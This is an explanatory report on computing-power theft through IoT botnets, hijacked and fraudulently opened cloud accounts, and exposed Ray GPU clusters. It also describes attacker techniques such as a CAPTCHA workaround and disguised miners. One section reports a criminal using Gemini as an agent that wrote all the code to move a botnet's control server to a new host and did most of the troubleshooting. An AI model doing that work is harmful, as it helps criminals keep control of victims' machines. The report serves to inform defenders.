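Parties that XLab could not identify took down Kimwolf's control domains at least three times in December 2025. After one takedown, the botnet went from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days, Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, told KrebsOnSecurity. The operators could rebuild so quickly because the same unprotected devices were still plugged in and reachable through IPIDEA, by most accounts the world's largest residential proxy service.

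IPIDEA closed the hole on 28 December, after Brundage warned the company. That slowed Kimwolf's spread but did not remove the malware from devices already infected. KrebsOnSecurity reported that millions were still infected in late January. Meanwhile, the operators of other botnets had copied the method and were competing for the same devices.

On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany moved against the suspected operators. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices between them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). ("IoT" stands for the Internet of Things, meaning household and other devices with an internet connection.)

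Kimwolf seems to have come back within weeks. On 10 April, prosecutors filed charges against Jacob Butler, a Canadian who had denied involvement when Krebs interviewed him. In the supporting affidavit, Peterson reports that security experts believed the botnet was operating again, with attacks in the single-digit terabits per second, less than a third of the record. The seizure probably weakened the botnet, although the size of an attack also depends on its operators' choices.

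Canadian police arrested Butler on 20 May, as KrebsOnSecurity reports, and Canada has since extradited him to the United States. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version of the malware that looks up its control server in a public directory on the Ethereum blockchain. No company runs that directory, so investigators have nobody to serve with a court order. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found this version on 3 February and believes the developers were responding to the December takedowns. It predates the March seizure, so it doesn't show that the botnet has recovered. Nobody outside the group seems to know whether the original developers wrote it.

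The authorities have also gone after the proxy services. The FBI and Google took down one called NetNut in the summer of 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). Past experience suggests that other services will take its customers. A service called 911S5 operated from 2014 until 2022, closing a week after Krebs published an investigation of it. Brundage and another specialist in proxy networks told Krebs that IPIDEA appears to be the second or third reincarnation of 911S5.

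Botnets can last much longer than Kimwolf has so far. Sality, a botnet of ordinary computers, had been active since at least 2003 when American and European authorities disrupted it on 31 August 2026. Its machines passed commands to one another, so there was no central server to seize. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the security company CrowdStrike cut off more than 15,000 infected machines, in the most complex botnet takeover it had attempted. At that size, Sality was less than a hundredth as large as Kimwolf.

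JDY, a network of home and small-office devices with ties to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, is the case closest to a determined adversary. Researchers first noticed it in late 2023 as part of a larger botnet, KV, which the U.S. government later disrupted. *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that by June 2026 JDY was active again and scanning for targets, especially in American military networks. Its users want cover for espionage, so a takedown that makes a botnet less profitable gives them little reason to stop.

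### Moving a botnet with AI help

Rebuilding after a takedown also takes labour, because someone has to set up a new control server, reconnect the infected machines and find out why some don't respond. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* shows an AI agent doing most of that work. The security firm obtained 200 logs of sessions between a Russian-speaking criminal and Google's Gemini, covering about a month in the spring of 2026. The criminal controlled eight computers at a dental clinic, and security software had begun to block their connection to his server.

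On 23 March he told the agent to move the botnet to a new server, which was running six minutes later. When he came back from a break an hour and a half later, he discovered that none of the eight computers had connected to it. The agent eventually found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and told him to shut it down. All the computers were back two hours and forty minutes after the first instruction. The six minutes in Trend Micro's title therefore cover only setting up the server, and the break took up much of the remaining time.

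The agent wrote all the code and did about 90% of the troubleshooting. The criminal wrote 11% of the text in the month's logs and the agent wrote the rest, but this is a poor measure of who did the work because an AI agent produces far more words than a person giving it orders. Trend Micro estimates that an experienced developer could have written the botnet's code within a day. The agent saved perhaps a day or two of skilled labour, which matters most to someone who lacks the skill and would otherwise have to hire a developer.

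Trend Micro argues that takedowns will achieve less as rebuilding becomes this easy. That is probably true of losing a server, which Kimwolf's operators could already replace within days. But the agent only had to reconnect the dental clinic's computers, which were infected before the move. When the criminal asked Gemini for a program that would spread across a network and infect as many machines as possible, it refused.

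## Cloud accounts taken over with stolen credentials

A thief with the right cloud credential doesn't have to infect any machines, because the provider starts new ones on request. These machines are far more powerful than a television box, and some contain chips that companies use for AI.

The credential must belong to someone who has permission to start machines. USAID's attacker got one by guessing a password, which seems unusual. In nearly all the takeovers that Microsoft's incident responders investigated for their 2023 analysis, they found no sign of guessing and suspected that the credentials had leaked.

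### How credentials leak

Thieves sometimes find keys in code that developers have published by mistake. They also use infostealers, malware that copies the passwords and cookies saved in a browser. A cookie keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one may not have to log in. Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025) describes a gang that Google calls TRIPLESTRENGTH, which got at least some of its stolen logins from an infostealer named Racoon.

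Thieves can also collect credentials from a server they have already broken into. A server rented from AWS can look up its own credentials at an internal address, and so can any malware running on it. Lang reports that TeamTNT changed its scripts in 2022 to contact that address. Sysdig believes the group wanted to use any credentials it found to start more mining machines.

A leaked credential can keep working for years if nobody revokes it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) mentions an intruder who entered a company's systems in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 breach at a password-management company.

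### Timing the thieves with planted keys

Researchers have measured how quickly strangers pick up leaked keys by leaking some on purpose. They create an AWS key that gives access to nothing of value, post it publicly and log every attempt to use it. To make the bait more convincing, Unit 42 put its keys in copies of randomly chosen GitHub projects and made sure nobody could trace the keys back to the company.

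How soon someone uses an exposed key depends heavily on where it appears. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest first use that the firm Cybenari recorded in each place. The fastest was under a minute on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and about two minutes on both GitHub and PyPI, a similar library for Python. It was 50 minutes on the text-sharing site Pastebin, 47 hours on a web server and almost a week on Docker Hub, a library of packaged software. GitHub lets anyone list all its public projects, so a program can check new ones as they appear, while a thief searching web servers has to find the right file first.

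Other tests on GitHub gave similar results. Comparitech published its result as *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*. For Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), researchers put keys in 75 private projects and made each project public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Searchers found the keys after about six minutes. The longer delay may mean that they watch old projects turning public less closely than new code.

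The first person to use a planted key may not be a thief. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a site that monitors internet attacks, posted keys on GitHub and received alerts within minutes, but almost all the attempts to use the keys came from a single company. A searcher may also collect a key days before trying it. These experiments show that an owner can't count on having more than a few minutes to cancel a key, but they don't show how soon a thief would start mining with it.

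Providers look for leaked keys too. *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (adamj.eu, 2019) describes how a participant in a programming workshop accidentally published the instructor's AWS keys on GitHub. AWS called within minutes, but the instructor was in a conference talk and didn't answer.

### The November 2025 campaign

In the campaign that AWS detected on 2 November 2025, miners were running within ten minutes of the first login. The thieves had logins with almost full administrator powers, though AWS does not explain how they got them.

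The thieves used two kinds of computing. The first was containers, packaged programs that the provider can run without the customer managing a machine. They created dozens of container clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack. The sample settings that AWS published specified ten containers with 16 virtual processors each, so 50 clusters with those settings would request 8,000 virtual processors.

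The second was ordinary virtual machines. The thieves set up 14 groups of them, each set to start with 20 machines and able to grow to 999, for a total of 280 at the outset and a maximum of 13,986. AWS doesn't report how many machines actually started, and most customers' quotas would presumably have kept the total far below the maximum.

Some of the groups requested GPU machines, including a type with eight linked A100s. They requested these as spot instances, which are spare machines that AWS rents at a discount and can take back at short notice. Other groups requested CPU machines at full price. Requesting both kinds could yield more computing power because AWS sets separate quotas for them, though the discount itself doesn't benefit a thief who isn't paying.

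After starting the machines, the thieves turned on termination protection for all of them. This setting normally keeps an administrator from deleting a machine by accident. Victims had to turn it off before they could delete the machines, and it could also disrupt automatic clean-up tools. The Hacker News (2025) called the campaign's persistence methods "never-before-seen". Termination protection was a fairly small obstacle, because an administrator who knows about it can switch it off on every machine with a short script.

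The thieves also left behind a small program that anyone on the internet could trigger without logging in, and a new user with its own password and key. The user had full access to Amazon's email service, which AWS suspects the thieves wanted for phishing. Judging by the permissions AWS lists, neither the program nor the user could have started more machines, so cancelling the original credential should have stopped new launches. The existing machines would have kept running until somebody deleted them.

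AWS doesn't say how many customers the campaign hit. Docker Hub recorded more than 100,000 downloads of the package containing the miner, but that is a poor guide to the number of victims because one account could download it hundreds of times.

### How quickly mining starts

Another widely repeated figure is much shorter than ten minutes. According to ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* (2021), Google found that 58% of compromised machines had miners on them within 22 seconds of the break-in. Those machines were already running, so the thief's script only had to download a program. In an account takeover, the thief also has to check permissions, request machines and wait for them to start.

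Starting a large number of machines takes longer than the ten minutes to the first miner at AWS. In one attack that Microsoft charted, the thief took three hours to launch all the GPU machines, moving from one of the provider's regions to the next.

A thief can steal computing power without an administrator's account. SC Media describes a group, which Microsoft calls Storm-1977, that guessed passwords at educational organisations and used one guest account to create more than 200 containers for mining cryptocurrency.

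### The size of the bills

Microsoft's figure of more than $300,000 could be one customer's bill or the total for several, because the company attributes it to "targeted organizations". It does not say how many customers the figure covers or how long the mining lasted. The figure of roughly $500,000 at USAID is clearer because it applies to one customer and comes from documents that FedScoop's reporters saw. FedScoop does not report whether the agency paid it.

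Both bills look larger than usual. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026), which summarises research by CrowdStrike, puts the cost of this kind of theft at $10,000 to more than $100,000. CrowdStrike sells protection against such theft, and its customers may not be typical.

A bill alone doesn't show how many machines the thief had. At $25 an hour per machine, for example, $500,000 would pay for 100 machines for a little over eight days or 1,000 machines for 20 hours.

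### Why the thief earns so little

Lang's estimate that victims pay $53 for every dollar the thief earns is also a headline figure in Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022). It is the median cost of mining one Monero coin on a variety of AWS machines, $11,000, divided by the coin's price at the time, a little over $200. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on how much TeamTNT mined.

The size of the machine doesn't matter much either. A machine with more processors mines faster, but its hourly price rises roughly in proportion.

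The ratio is based on the price of machines rented to mine cryptocurrency, as happens in an account takeover. It fits TeamTNT less well because that group was known mainly for breaking into servers that were already running. The owners were already paying for those servers, so a hidden miner may have slowed them down without adding much to the bill.

The gap is so wide because miners compete for a fixed supply of new coins. As more of them join, each machine earns less, and people with cheap electricity and their own hardware can keep mining after everyone else starts losing money. A cloud provider's price has to cover electricity, hardware, the building, staff and a profit. Microsoft concludes that mining in the cloud isn't financially viable for anyone who pays for the machines.

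A thief who mines on a stolen cloud account doesn't pay for the machines, so earning less than two cents per dollar of the victim's bill is still a profit. The thief only has to put effort into getting the credential and risk losing it. It therefore makes sense to choose the machines that mine fastest, whatever they cost, and Microsoft found that thieves often chose GPUs.

A thief could waste less by renting out the stolen machines at a steep discount, and TRIPLESTRENGTH did advertise access to servers at several cloud providers. But a seller has to find buyers and win their trust, while a mining pool pays anyone who does the work. Someone who wanted the computing for their own use would not need buyers. The victim's bill is a better guide than the thief's income to how much computing such a person could get.

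The ratio isn't a reliable way to estimate the bill in other cases. In one theft from an American technology company, CrowdStrike found that the thief's wallet had received 88.89 Monero, worth about $41,000. At Sysdig's 2022 cost per coin, mining that much would have cost nearly $1 million, far above CrowdStrike's usual range. But some of the coins may have come from other victims, and the cost of mining a coin has probably changed since 2022.

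### What share of break-ins lead to mining

Google has published the longest series of figures on what intruders do in its cloud. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) examined 50 recently compromised machines and found that thieves had used 86% of them for mining. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024) quotes two later figures on intrusions by motive. The table also includes the reports for two later periods, but their charts measure other things.

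| Period | What Google counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 compromised machines | 86% used for mining |
| Second half of 2023 | intrusions | 65% motivated by mining |
| First half of 2024 | intrusions | nearly 59% motivated by mining |
| Second half of 2024 | what intruders did after getting in | 62.2% tried to reach other systems |
| Second half of 2025 | intruders' aims, across several providers | 73% targeted data, 5% hijacked resources |

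The share fell by about six percentage points between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. The earlier fall from 86% is harder to interpret because the first sample was small and consisted of machines, while the later figures count intrusions. One intruder can compromise many machines in a single intrusion.

The last row covers cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, so the change from 59% to 5% should not be read as a collapse in mining. A company is much more likely to hire specialists after losing its customers' data than after finding a miner. In addition, Google Cloud's examples for the 5% are about sending phishing messages, not mining.

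The same report found a big change in how intruders got into Google's cloud. Weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of break-ins in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second. Flaws in customers' software rose from 2.9% to 44.5% and became the most common way in. In one case, attackers installed miners within about 48 hours of the announcement of a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

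Google suggests that its stricter default settings and better protection of credentials may have pushed attackers towards software flaws. That's possible, but Google gives only percentages, so the number of break-ins involving weak credentials may not have fallen. It would have stayed the same if total break-ins rose by about 73%, and a rush to exploit a few new flaws could have caused that. A thief who enters through a software flaw gets a machine that is already running, but not necessarily an account that can start more.

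Other sources don't reliably count thefts of computing power for mining either. CrowdStrike (2026) reports a 171% rise in cloud crime for profit, but that figure combines mining with the theft of credentials, digital money and access to AI models.

### Who noticed, and when

Published accounts usually identify who discovered a theft but rarely how long it had been going on.

| Case | Who noticed | How soon |
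|---|---|---|
| AWS campaign, 2025 | AWS | not given for any victim |
| USAID, 2024 | Microsoft | not given |
| Microsoft's cases, to 2023 | not given | not given |
| TRIPLESTRENGTH, from 2023 | Google | not given |
| American technology company, 2025–26 | not given | not given |
| Workshop keys, 2019 | AWS | within minutes of the leak |

In the AWS campaign, the thieves' package appeared on Docker Hub on 29 October. If the thieves had not used another package before that, AWS noticed the campaign within about four days of its start. Its engineers spotted similar techniques in several customers' accounts, a pattern that no single customer could have seen. But AWS still described the campaign as ongoing in December.

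Google has had a similar experience with a gang called TRIPLESTRENGTH. At first, the gang started machines for mining cryptocurrency directly from stolen accounts. Later, it used stolen administrator accounts to add its own accounts as billing contacts on victims' projects, then used the added accounts to start large numbers of machines. Google spent several quarters disrupting the gang, with measures that included compulsory multifactor authentication and closer monitoring of billing changes.

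None of these reports describes a customer discovering the theft from a bill, probably because providers and security firms publish the cases they catch, while a customer who gets an unexpectedly large bill may just ask the provider for a refund. A customer who relied on a monthly bill could also miss the theft for weeks.

Customers could often have noticed much sooner. Microsoft found that logins with stolen credentials triggered high risk scores in its systems, even though thieves commonly logged in through proxy services. In one case, the launches also stood out because the thief used accounts that had never started a machine, requested GPUs for an organisation that had never used them and chose unfamiliar regions. Microsoft explains that thieves have to start many machines quickly to make the theft profitable, which tends to leave an obvious pattern.

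Some thieves try to hide their activity from the customer. Microsoft describes attackers who moved a victim's subscription, the part of the account that contains its machines, into another organisation's directory, which the attackers often controlled. Some of the activity records then went to the new directory, where the victim's security staff couldn't see them.

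## Cloud accounts opened by fraud

When a thief takes over a cloud account, its real owner may notice machines they never ordered. An account opened by fraud has no real owner, so only the provider can spot the theft. The thief also looks much like a desirable new client whose spending grows every month.

Two men obtained millions of dollars' worth of computing through fraudulently opened cloud accounts, largely by persuading providers to trust them. Other thieves have written programs that open thousands of accounts, each worth very little.

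### Ho Jun Jia and the borrowed millionaire

Ho Jun Jia, an unemployed Singaporean, opened an AWS account in his own name in 2016 to mine cryptocurrency. AWS barred him after a few months because he couldn't pay, according to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services* (2022). He returned the next year using someone else's identity.

Ho had been forging American driving licences for users of an online fraud forum. In return, the forum's owner gave him the personal and credit card details of about 70 people. One was Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. In October 2017, Ho used details such as Merrill's middle name and social security number to get through American Express's procedure for recovering a lost login. He then diverted the card company's emails to an address resembling Merrill's. On 3 November, he opened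 an AWS account in Merrill's name.

Each time AWS suspended the account to verify the customer's identity, Ho got the necessary documents from Merrill's American Express account. He also forged a driving licence for Merrill, using a photograph found online. The checks could confirm that Merrill existed and that the customer had documents in his name, but not that the customer was Merrill. This weakness also matters for rules that require providers to identify their customers.

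Ho obtained about $5.2 million worth of computing from AWS in less than three months. He used $1.87 million of it in December and $3.21 million in January. That leaves about $120,000 for November, which is roughly what he used per day in January.

The charges for December failed, but Ho persuaded AWS to keep the machines running. AWS suspended the account on 27 January 2018, after emailing "Merrill" several times about earlier bills without reaching him. January's purchases made up 62% of the total, so AWS could probably have avoided most of the loss by stopping the service at the first large unpaid bill.

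American prosecutors also charged Ho. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019) alleges that he tricked providers into granting him more processing power, more storage and deferred billing, and that he was briefly among AWS's largest customers by "data usage". That measure is puzzling because mining moves very little data. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. Merrill later got the money back, according to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022).

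Ho also used Merrill's details to get about $250,000 worth of computing from Google. When he tried the scheme on AWS again, posing as a man named Harold Borland, he got $21 worth. The Star doesn't explain why he got so little. This looks like one of the rare failed attempts on public record.

Between November 2017 and March 2018, Ho acquired about 1,468 units of the cryptocurrency Ether, which Singapore prosecutors valued at S$818,000 to S$2.14 million (roughly US$600,000 to US$1.6 million). On those figures, the providers supplied between $3.50 and $9 worth of computing for each dollar of Ether. This ratio is rough because prosecutors said Ho had mined the Ether "in part" with the AWS machines, and he may have mined other currencies too. He sold 203 units for almost S$350,000, which he spent on online gambling and personal expenses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files*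 (2024).

The police traced one of Ho's user names to his social media accounts and arrested him in September 2019. He pleaded guilty to 12 charges, including cheating, unauthorised access and drug use, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in June 2022.

### Charles Parks and the next account

Charles Parks, from Nebraska, used an imaginary training company to get higher limits and also persuaded providers to defer his bills, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). Deferred billing is especially useful to a fraudster because the provider has no overdue bills to warn it, as AWS did when it cut Ho off.

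DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* reports that a company based in Seattle lost $2.5 million and one based in Redmond, Washington, lost more than $969,000. Prosecutors didn't name the companies, but the descriptions fit Amazon and Microsoft. Parks started thousands of high-powered machines during the scheme, according to Bitdefender, a security firm.

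Prosecutors alleged that a Nebraska man opened five accounts at one cloud provider, as Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. He twice began using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the old one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". The provider had recognised the fraud but still failed to keep him out, perhaps because he had the next account ready.

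If Parks used the five accounts one after another for the whole eight months, each lasted about seven weeks on average. They could have lasted longer if he ran several at once, or for less time if there were gaps between them. The average unpaid bill per account would be about $194,000 if all five were at the Redmond company and $500,000 if they were at the Seattle one.

In a YouTube video in September 2022, Parks boasted that he had spent ten days writing a "crypto script" and then not worked for the rest of the year. He was promoting himself as an expert on getting rich, and the claim seems exaggerated. The script may have automated the mining, but he still put effort into deflecting the providers' questions to keep the accounts open.

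Parks mined Ether, Litecoin and Monero. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Both men mined when cryptocurrency prices were soaring, as they were in late 2017 and again in 2021. This helps explain why they wasted so much less than Lang's ratio of 53 to 1 would suggest. Both also mined Ether, which people generally mined on GPUs until Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022, so they probably got large numbers of GPU machines, although the published accounts don't identify the chips.

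The arrests came too late to limit what either man took. Police arrested Ho 20 months after AWS closed his main account, and Parks more than two and a half years after his scheme ended.

### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

Many online services give new users a little free computing, hoping that some will later pay for more. Each allowance is small, so a thief who wants a useful amount of computing needs many accounts. PurpleUrchin, a cryptocurrency mining operation run by a South African group, opened them automatically.

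Morin (2022) first reported the operation for Sysdig in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*. The most detailed account is Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, based on more than 250 gigabytes of the group's own software and data. Unit 42 calls the group Automated Libra and traced its activity back to August 2019. It counted more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, a service that runs customers' applications.

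On GitHub, the group's program opened a web browser and filled in the sign-up form by simulating a keyboard and mouse. GitHub then displayed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, which asked the user to pick out a spiral galaxy from several pictures. The program used two commands from a free image-editing toolkit to invert the colours of each picture and calculate how lopsided the distribution of red values was. It then chose the picture with the lowest score, without having to recognise a galaxy.

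GitHub then emailed a code to the new user, and another script read it from a Gmail inbox. The program could then create a project and start up to 64 jobs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs developers' automated tasks. The jobs downloaded mining software. Other parts of the system traded the mined coins on exchanges, so the group had automated nearly everything from sign-up to sale.

At its peak in November 2022, the system created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. It can't have kept that up for long if Unit 42's count is anywhere near complete, because only about 30,000 of the known accounts were on services other than Heroku. At that rate, the system could have created that many in a week.

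Unit 42 didn't measure how often the CAPTCHA trick worked or how much the group mined. Some accounts had used more than their free allowances and owed money, apparently after the group signed up with fake or stolen payment cards. One of the largest unpaid balances the researchers found was $190. They suspect others were much larger but give no example.

### Mining on free testing services

Miners have especially favored continuous integration (CI) services such as GitHub Actions, which automatically build and test a program's code whenever a developer changes it. Building and testing software can keep a processor busy for a long time, so a mining job doesn't stand out as it would on an ordinary website.

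Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the practice in *Robbery on DevOps*. Like Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, they traced miners through wallet and pool addresses. They searched for these addresses in GitHub projects and CI service logs, and found 1,974 cases of mining between 2014 and 2021, involving 607 GitHub accounts and 104 wallets.

The researchers grouped the cases into 30 campaigns on 11 major CI services. Some miners set up a loop in which the service's notice that one job had finished triggered the next. The longest-running mining lasted 33 months. Total revenue came to more than $20,000 a month. If that total covers all 30 campaigns, they averaged less than $700 a month each.

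The search could find only miners who left a wallet or pool address visible to the researchers. PurpleUrchin's GitHub jobs fetched their instructions from an outside website, so a search of the project files alone could have missed them. The group alone later opened more than 200 times as many accounts as the whole study found, which suggests that the figure of 607 falls far short of the full extent of the practice.

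*Crypto miners are killing free CI*, published by the CI company LayerCI, includes a script that a thief used to mine cryptocurrency on these services. The script opened a web browser on the testing machine, loaded a page containing a Monero miner much like Coinhive's, and closed the browser after 52 to 57 minutes, presumably to finish before a one-hour limit. Coinhive's visitors had soon left the page, but this browser stayed open for almost an hour and could be reopened with every new job.

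Li and colleagues also tested a defence called Cijitter, which adds small delays to jobs that use memory in the steady, intensive way typical of mining. In their tests, the delays made mining unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary jobs slowed by less than 10%. The delays would discourage someone who mines for money, but a determined adversary running a different kind of program might not trigger them, or might tolerate them.

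### Accounts for sale

A thief can buy accounts instead of opening them. In December 2023, Microsoft announced action against a group it calls Storm-1152, which had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. The group also sold tools for getting past identity checks at other technology companies.

This is by far the largest number of accounts in any of these cases, but it is almost useless as a measure of stolen computing. A Microsoft account can be little more than an email address, and Microsoft counted the accounts the group had created rather than those that criminals had used. Microsoft said the group earned "millions of dollars", but even $10 million would be little more than a cent per account.

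The low price shows how little protection an email check provides. Many services, such as GitHub, email new users a code, which proves only that the user can read the inbox. One of Microsoft's customers responded to an attack linked to the group by blocking every new sign-up from an Outlook or Hotmail address, which also turned away honest people.

### A few large accounts or many small ones

The two kinds of fraud get past different checks and produce different kinds of computing.

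| Scheme | Accounts | Value of an account | How the thief got past the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–18 | at least three | $5.2 million for the largest | a real person's documents and a forged licence |
| Parks, 2021 | at least six, allegedly | $194,000 or more on average at one provider | invented business plans and several identities |
| PurpleUrchin, 2019–22 | more than 130,000 | $190 for one of the largest known debts | a program that solved puzzles and read emails |

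About 27,000 accounts owing $190 each would together owe as much as Ho's main AWS account. A program that opens three to five accounts a minute could create that many in less than a week, but each would need a payment card that the provider accepted, at least at first. Free accounts avoid that problem but yield much less.

The small accounts are also a poor substitute for large ones if the thief needs linked GPUs. A free testing job typically runs on an ordinary processor for a limited time, but a thief with a large account at a major provider can, in principle, rent GPUs that are already linked.

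Getting a large account took a lot of persuasion. The Singapore Police Force says Ho posed as Merrill at least 40 times in three months. Each request for documents or payment gave AWS another chance to stop him, whereas PurpleUrchin could lose thousands of accounts without having to explain itself. Providers still lost millions to Ho and Parks despite having many such chances.

### The end of many free plans

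As miners moved from one free service to another, the companies running the services began to restrict their free offers. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* lists ten services that miners had abused, including GitHub, GitLab, Microsoft Azure and CircleCI. When a free allowance ran out, the gangs registered again, which kept the services' machines at full load and slowed them for other users.

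Travis CI, one of the ten, stopped offering unlimited free testing to open-source projects in November 2020, complaining that miners and other abusers were tying up its machines. In May 2021, GitLab began asking new free users for a payment card number before they could run jobs on its shared machines, to discourage mining. In August 2022, Heroku announced that it would stop offering free plans from 28 November because its staff were spending so much effort on fraud and abuse.

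Ending a free plan stops people from mining on it, but some go elsewhere. Heroku had hosted roughly three-quarters of PurpleUrchin's known accounts, and Unit 42 found that the group's GitHub sign-ups rose sharply in November 2022, the month Heroku's free plans ended. The timing suggests the group was replacing its lost accounts, but it isn't proof. The group was already using GitHub and may just have improved its sign-up program, and Unit 42 could see only some of the accounts.

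Smaller restrictions had a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that miners changed their methods as CI services added protections, and Aqua Security's *The New Octocat Coin* describes ways around the limits on free plans. GitLab's card requirement makes each new account more expensive to open, but PurpleUrchin's apparent use of fake and stolen cards shows that some thieves can meet it.

Miners were still abusing cloud services two years after Heroku's decision. *Anatomy of an abusive cryptominer campaign* (2024), by the web host Netlify, traced a campaign whose wallets had received only about $6,500 in total. Netlify estimates that the campaign cost the affected companies $20,000 to $30,000 a month while it was active. Nobody seems to have published a count of such campaigns before and after the restrictions, so it isn't clear whether free-plan mining has become rarer overall.

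## Break-ins to GPU clusters used for AI

Companies and universities have assembled GPU clusters for AI, and some have left the software that runs them open to anyone on the internet. A thief can use these linked GPUs without persuading a provider to rent them out.

### What an open scheduler gives away

A cluster needs a scheduler, a program that keeps track of which machines are free and assigns work to them. Ray, an open-source framework, does this for many AI companies. A user sends a job, which can be any program, to an address on the cluster. Ray divides the work among the machines, starts it on each one and collects the results. This lets a researcher who knows a little Python spread a model across many machines when it is too large for one.

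The job interface had no login when Oligo Security, a firm that sells protection for running software, examined it in 2024. Anyone who could reach that one address could submit a job and, through it, use every machine in the cluster, including those they could not contact directly.

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, regards Ray's lack of a login as intended behaviour. In its documentation, it tells owners to keep the cluster on a protected network and control access there. When security researchers reported five flaws in late 2023, Anyscale fixed four. It disputed that the fifth, the missing login, was a flaw, but planned to add a login eventually. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in the same catalogue as *Resource Hijacking*, records the dispute.

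Anyscale's advice was sound, because a firewall rule would have kept strangers out. But many scanning tools skip disputed flaws, and some ready-made installation files for Ray accepted connections from any network by default. Industry experts whom Oligo Security consulted hadn't heard of the job interface.

### ShadowRay, 2023–24

Oligo Security called the flaw ShadowRay and found hundreds of clusters that intruders had already entered. Most of the machines had GPUs, including Nvidia's A6000, a workstation chip. Intruders had usually installed miners or set up a way to run further commands. Some of the evidence came from the victims' Ray dashboards, which listed past jobs for anyone to see.

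The earliest trace of an intruder dates from 5 September 2023, nearly seven months before the report. The first miner that Oligo Security noticed dates from 21 February 2024. The intruders may have held some clusters for months before mining on them, or the researchers may have missed earlier miners.

Oligo Security valued the machines that "might have been compromised" at almost a billion dollars. It didn't say how many machines there were, or whether the figure was their purchase price or a year's rent. The only price in its report is for the most expensive type of GPU machine on AWS, which rents for $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. A billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of those for a year.

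That total looks too high. If there were 300 clusters, for example, each would have to be worth more than $3 million a year on average, about the value of the largest cluster the firm described in its next investigation. The thief's rank in one mining pool, 148th out of 3,216, is also low for someone with a large share of a billion dollars' worth of hardware. However, the thieves may have spread their mining over several pools.

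### ShadowRay 2.0, 2025

Nearly two years later, other thieves were using the same opening in Ray. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that Oligo Security looked at Ray again after noticing it on some customers' systems, and found the new campaign in early November 2025. They saw signs that it could have begun in September 2024, fourteen months earlier. They don't say how long the thieves held a typical cluster, and the only duration they give for a single victim is 22 hours, for a remote command session.

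Once inside a cluster, the thieves used Ray to list every working machine and start the malware on each. They looked especially for A100s, the AI chips that preceded the H100. The largest cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent.

By those numbers, each machine cost no more than about 46 cents an hour. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of a single A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so nearly all of the machines must have been ordinary servers. The whole sum would have paid for only about 85 to 150 A100s, though that many could still hold a model with a trillion parameters if they were linked.

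The thieves limited their miners to about 60% of a cluster's capacity and disguised them as routine system programs. On one GPU machine, the miner used about 24 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle.

Several gangs had broken into the same clusters, and their scripts shut down rival miners and often the owner's work. One gang can therefore lose a cluster to another before the owner notices anything.

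On 5 November, after a report from Oligo Security, GitLab removed the account that distributed the malware. The thieves moved to GitHub five days later. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. The removals interrupted updates to the malware, but the clusters' owners still had to restrict access to them.

More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet by then, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some were decoys set up by researchers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only that a portion were vulnerable or already compromised. Part of the growth may reflect Ray's popularity. But even if only one in ten was a real, unprotected cluster, there would be 23,000, well above the earlier total.

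### SANSAR, 2026

Thieves were still getting in this way in late October 2026, according to *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026). Elastic Security Labs, a software company's research team, analysed an intrusion that began at an exposed Ray interface. The intruder listed the GPUs, then installed a toolkit called SANSAR, which manages one miner for CPUs and another for GPUs.

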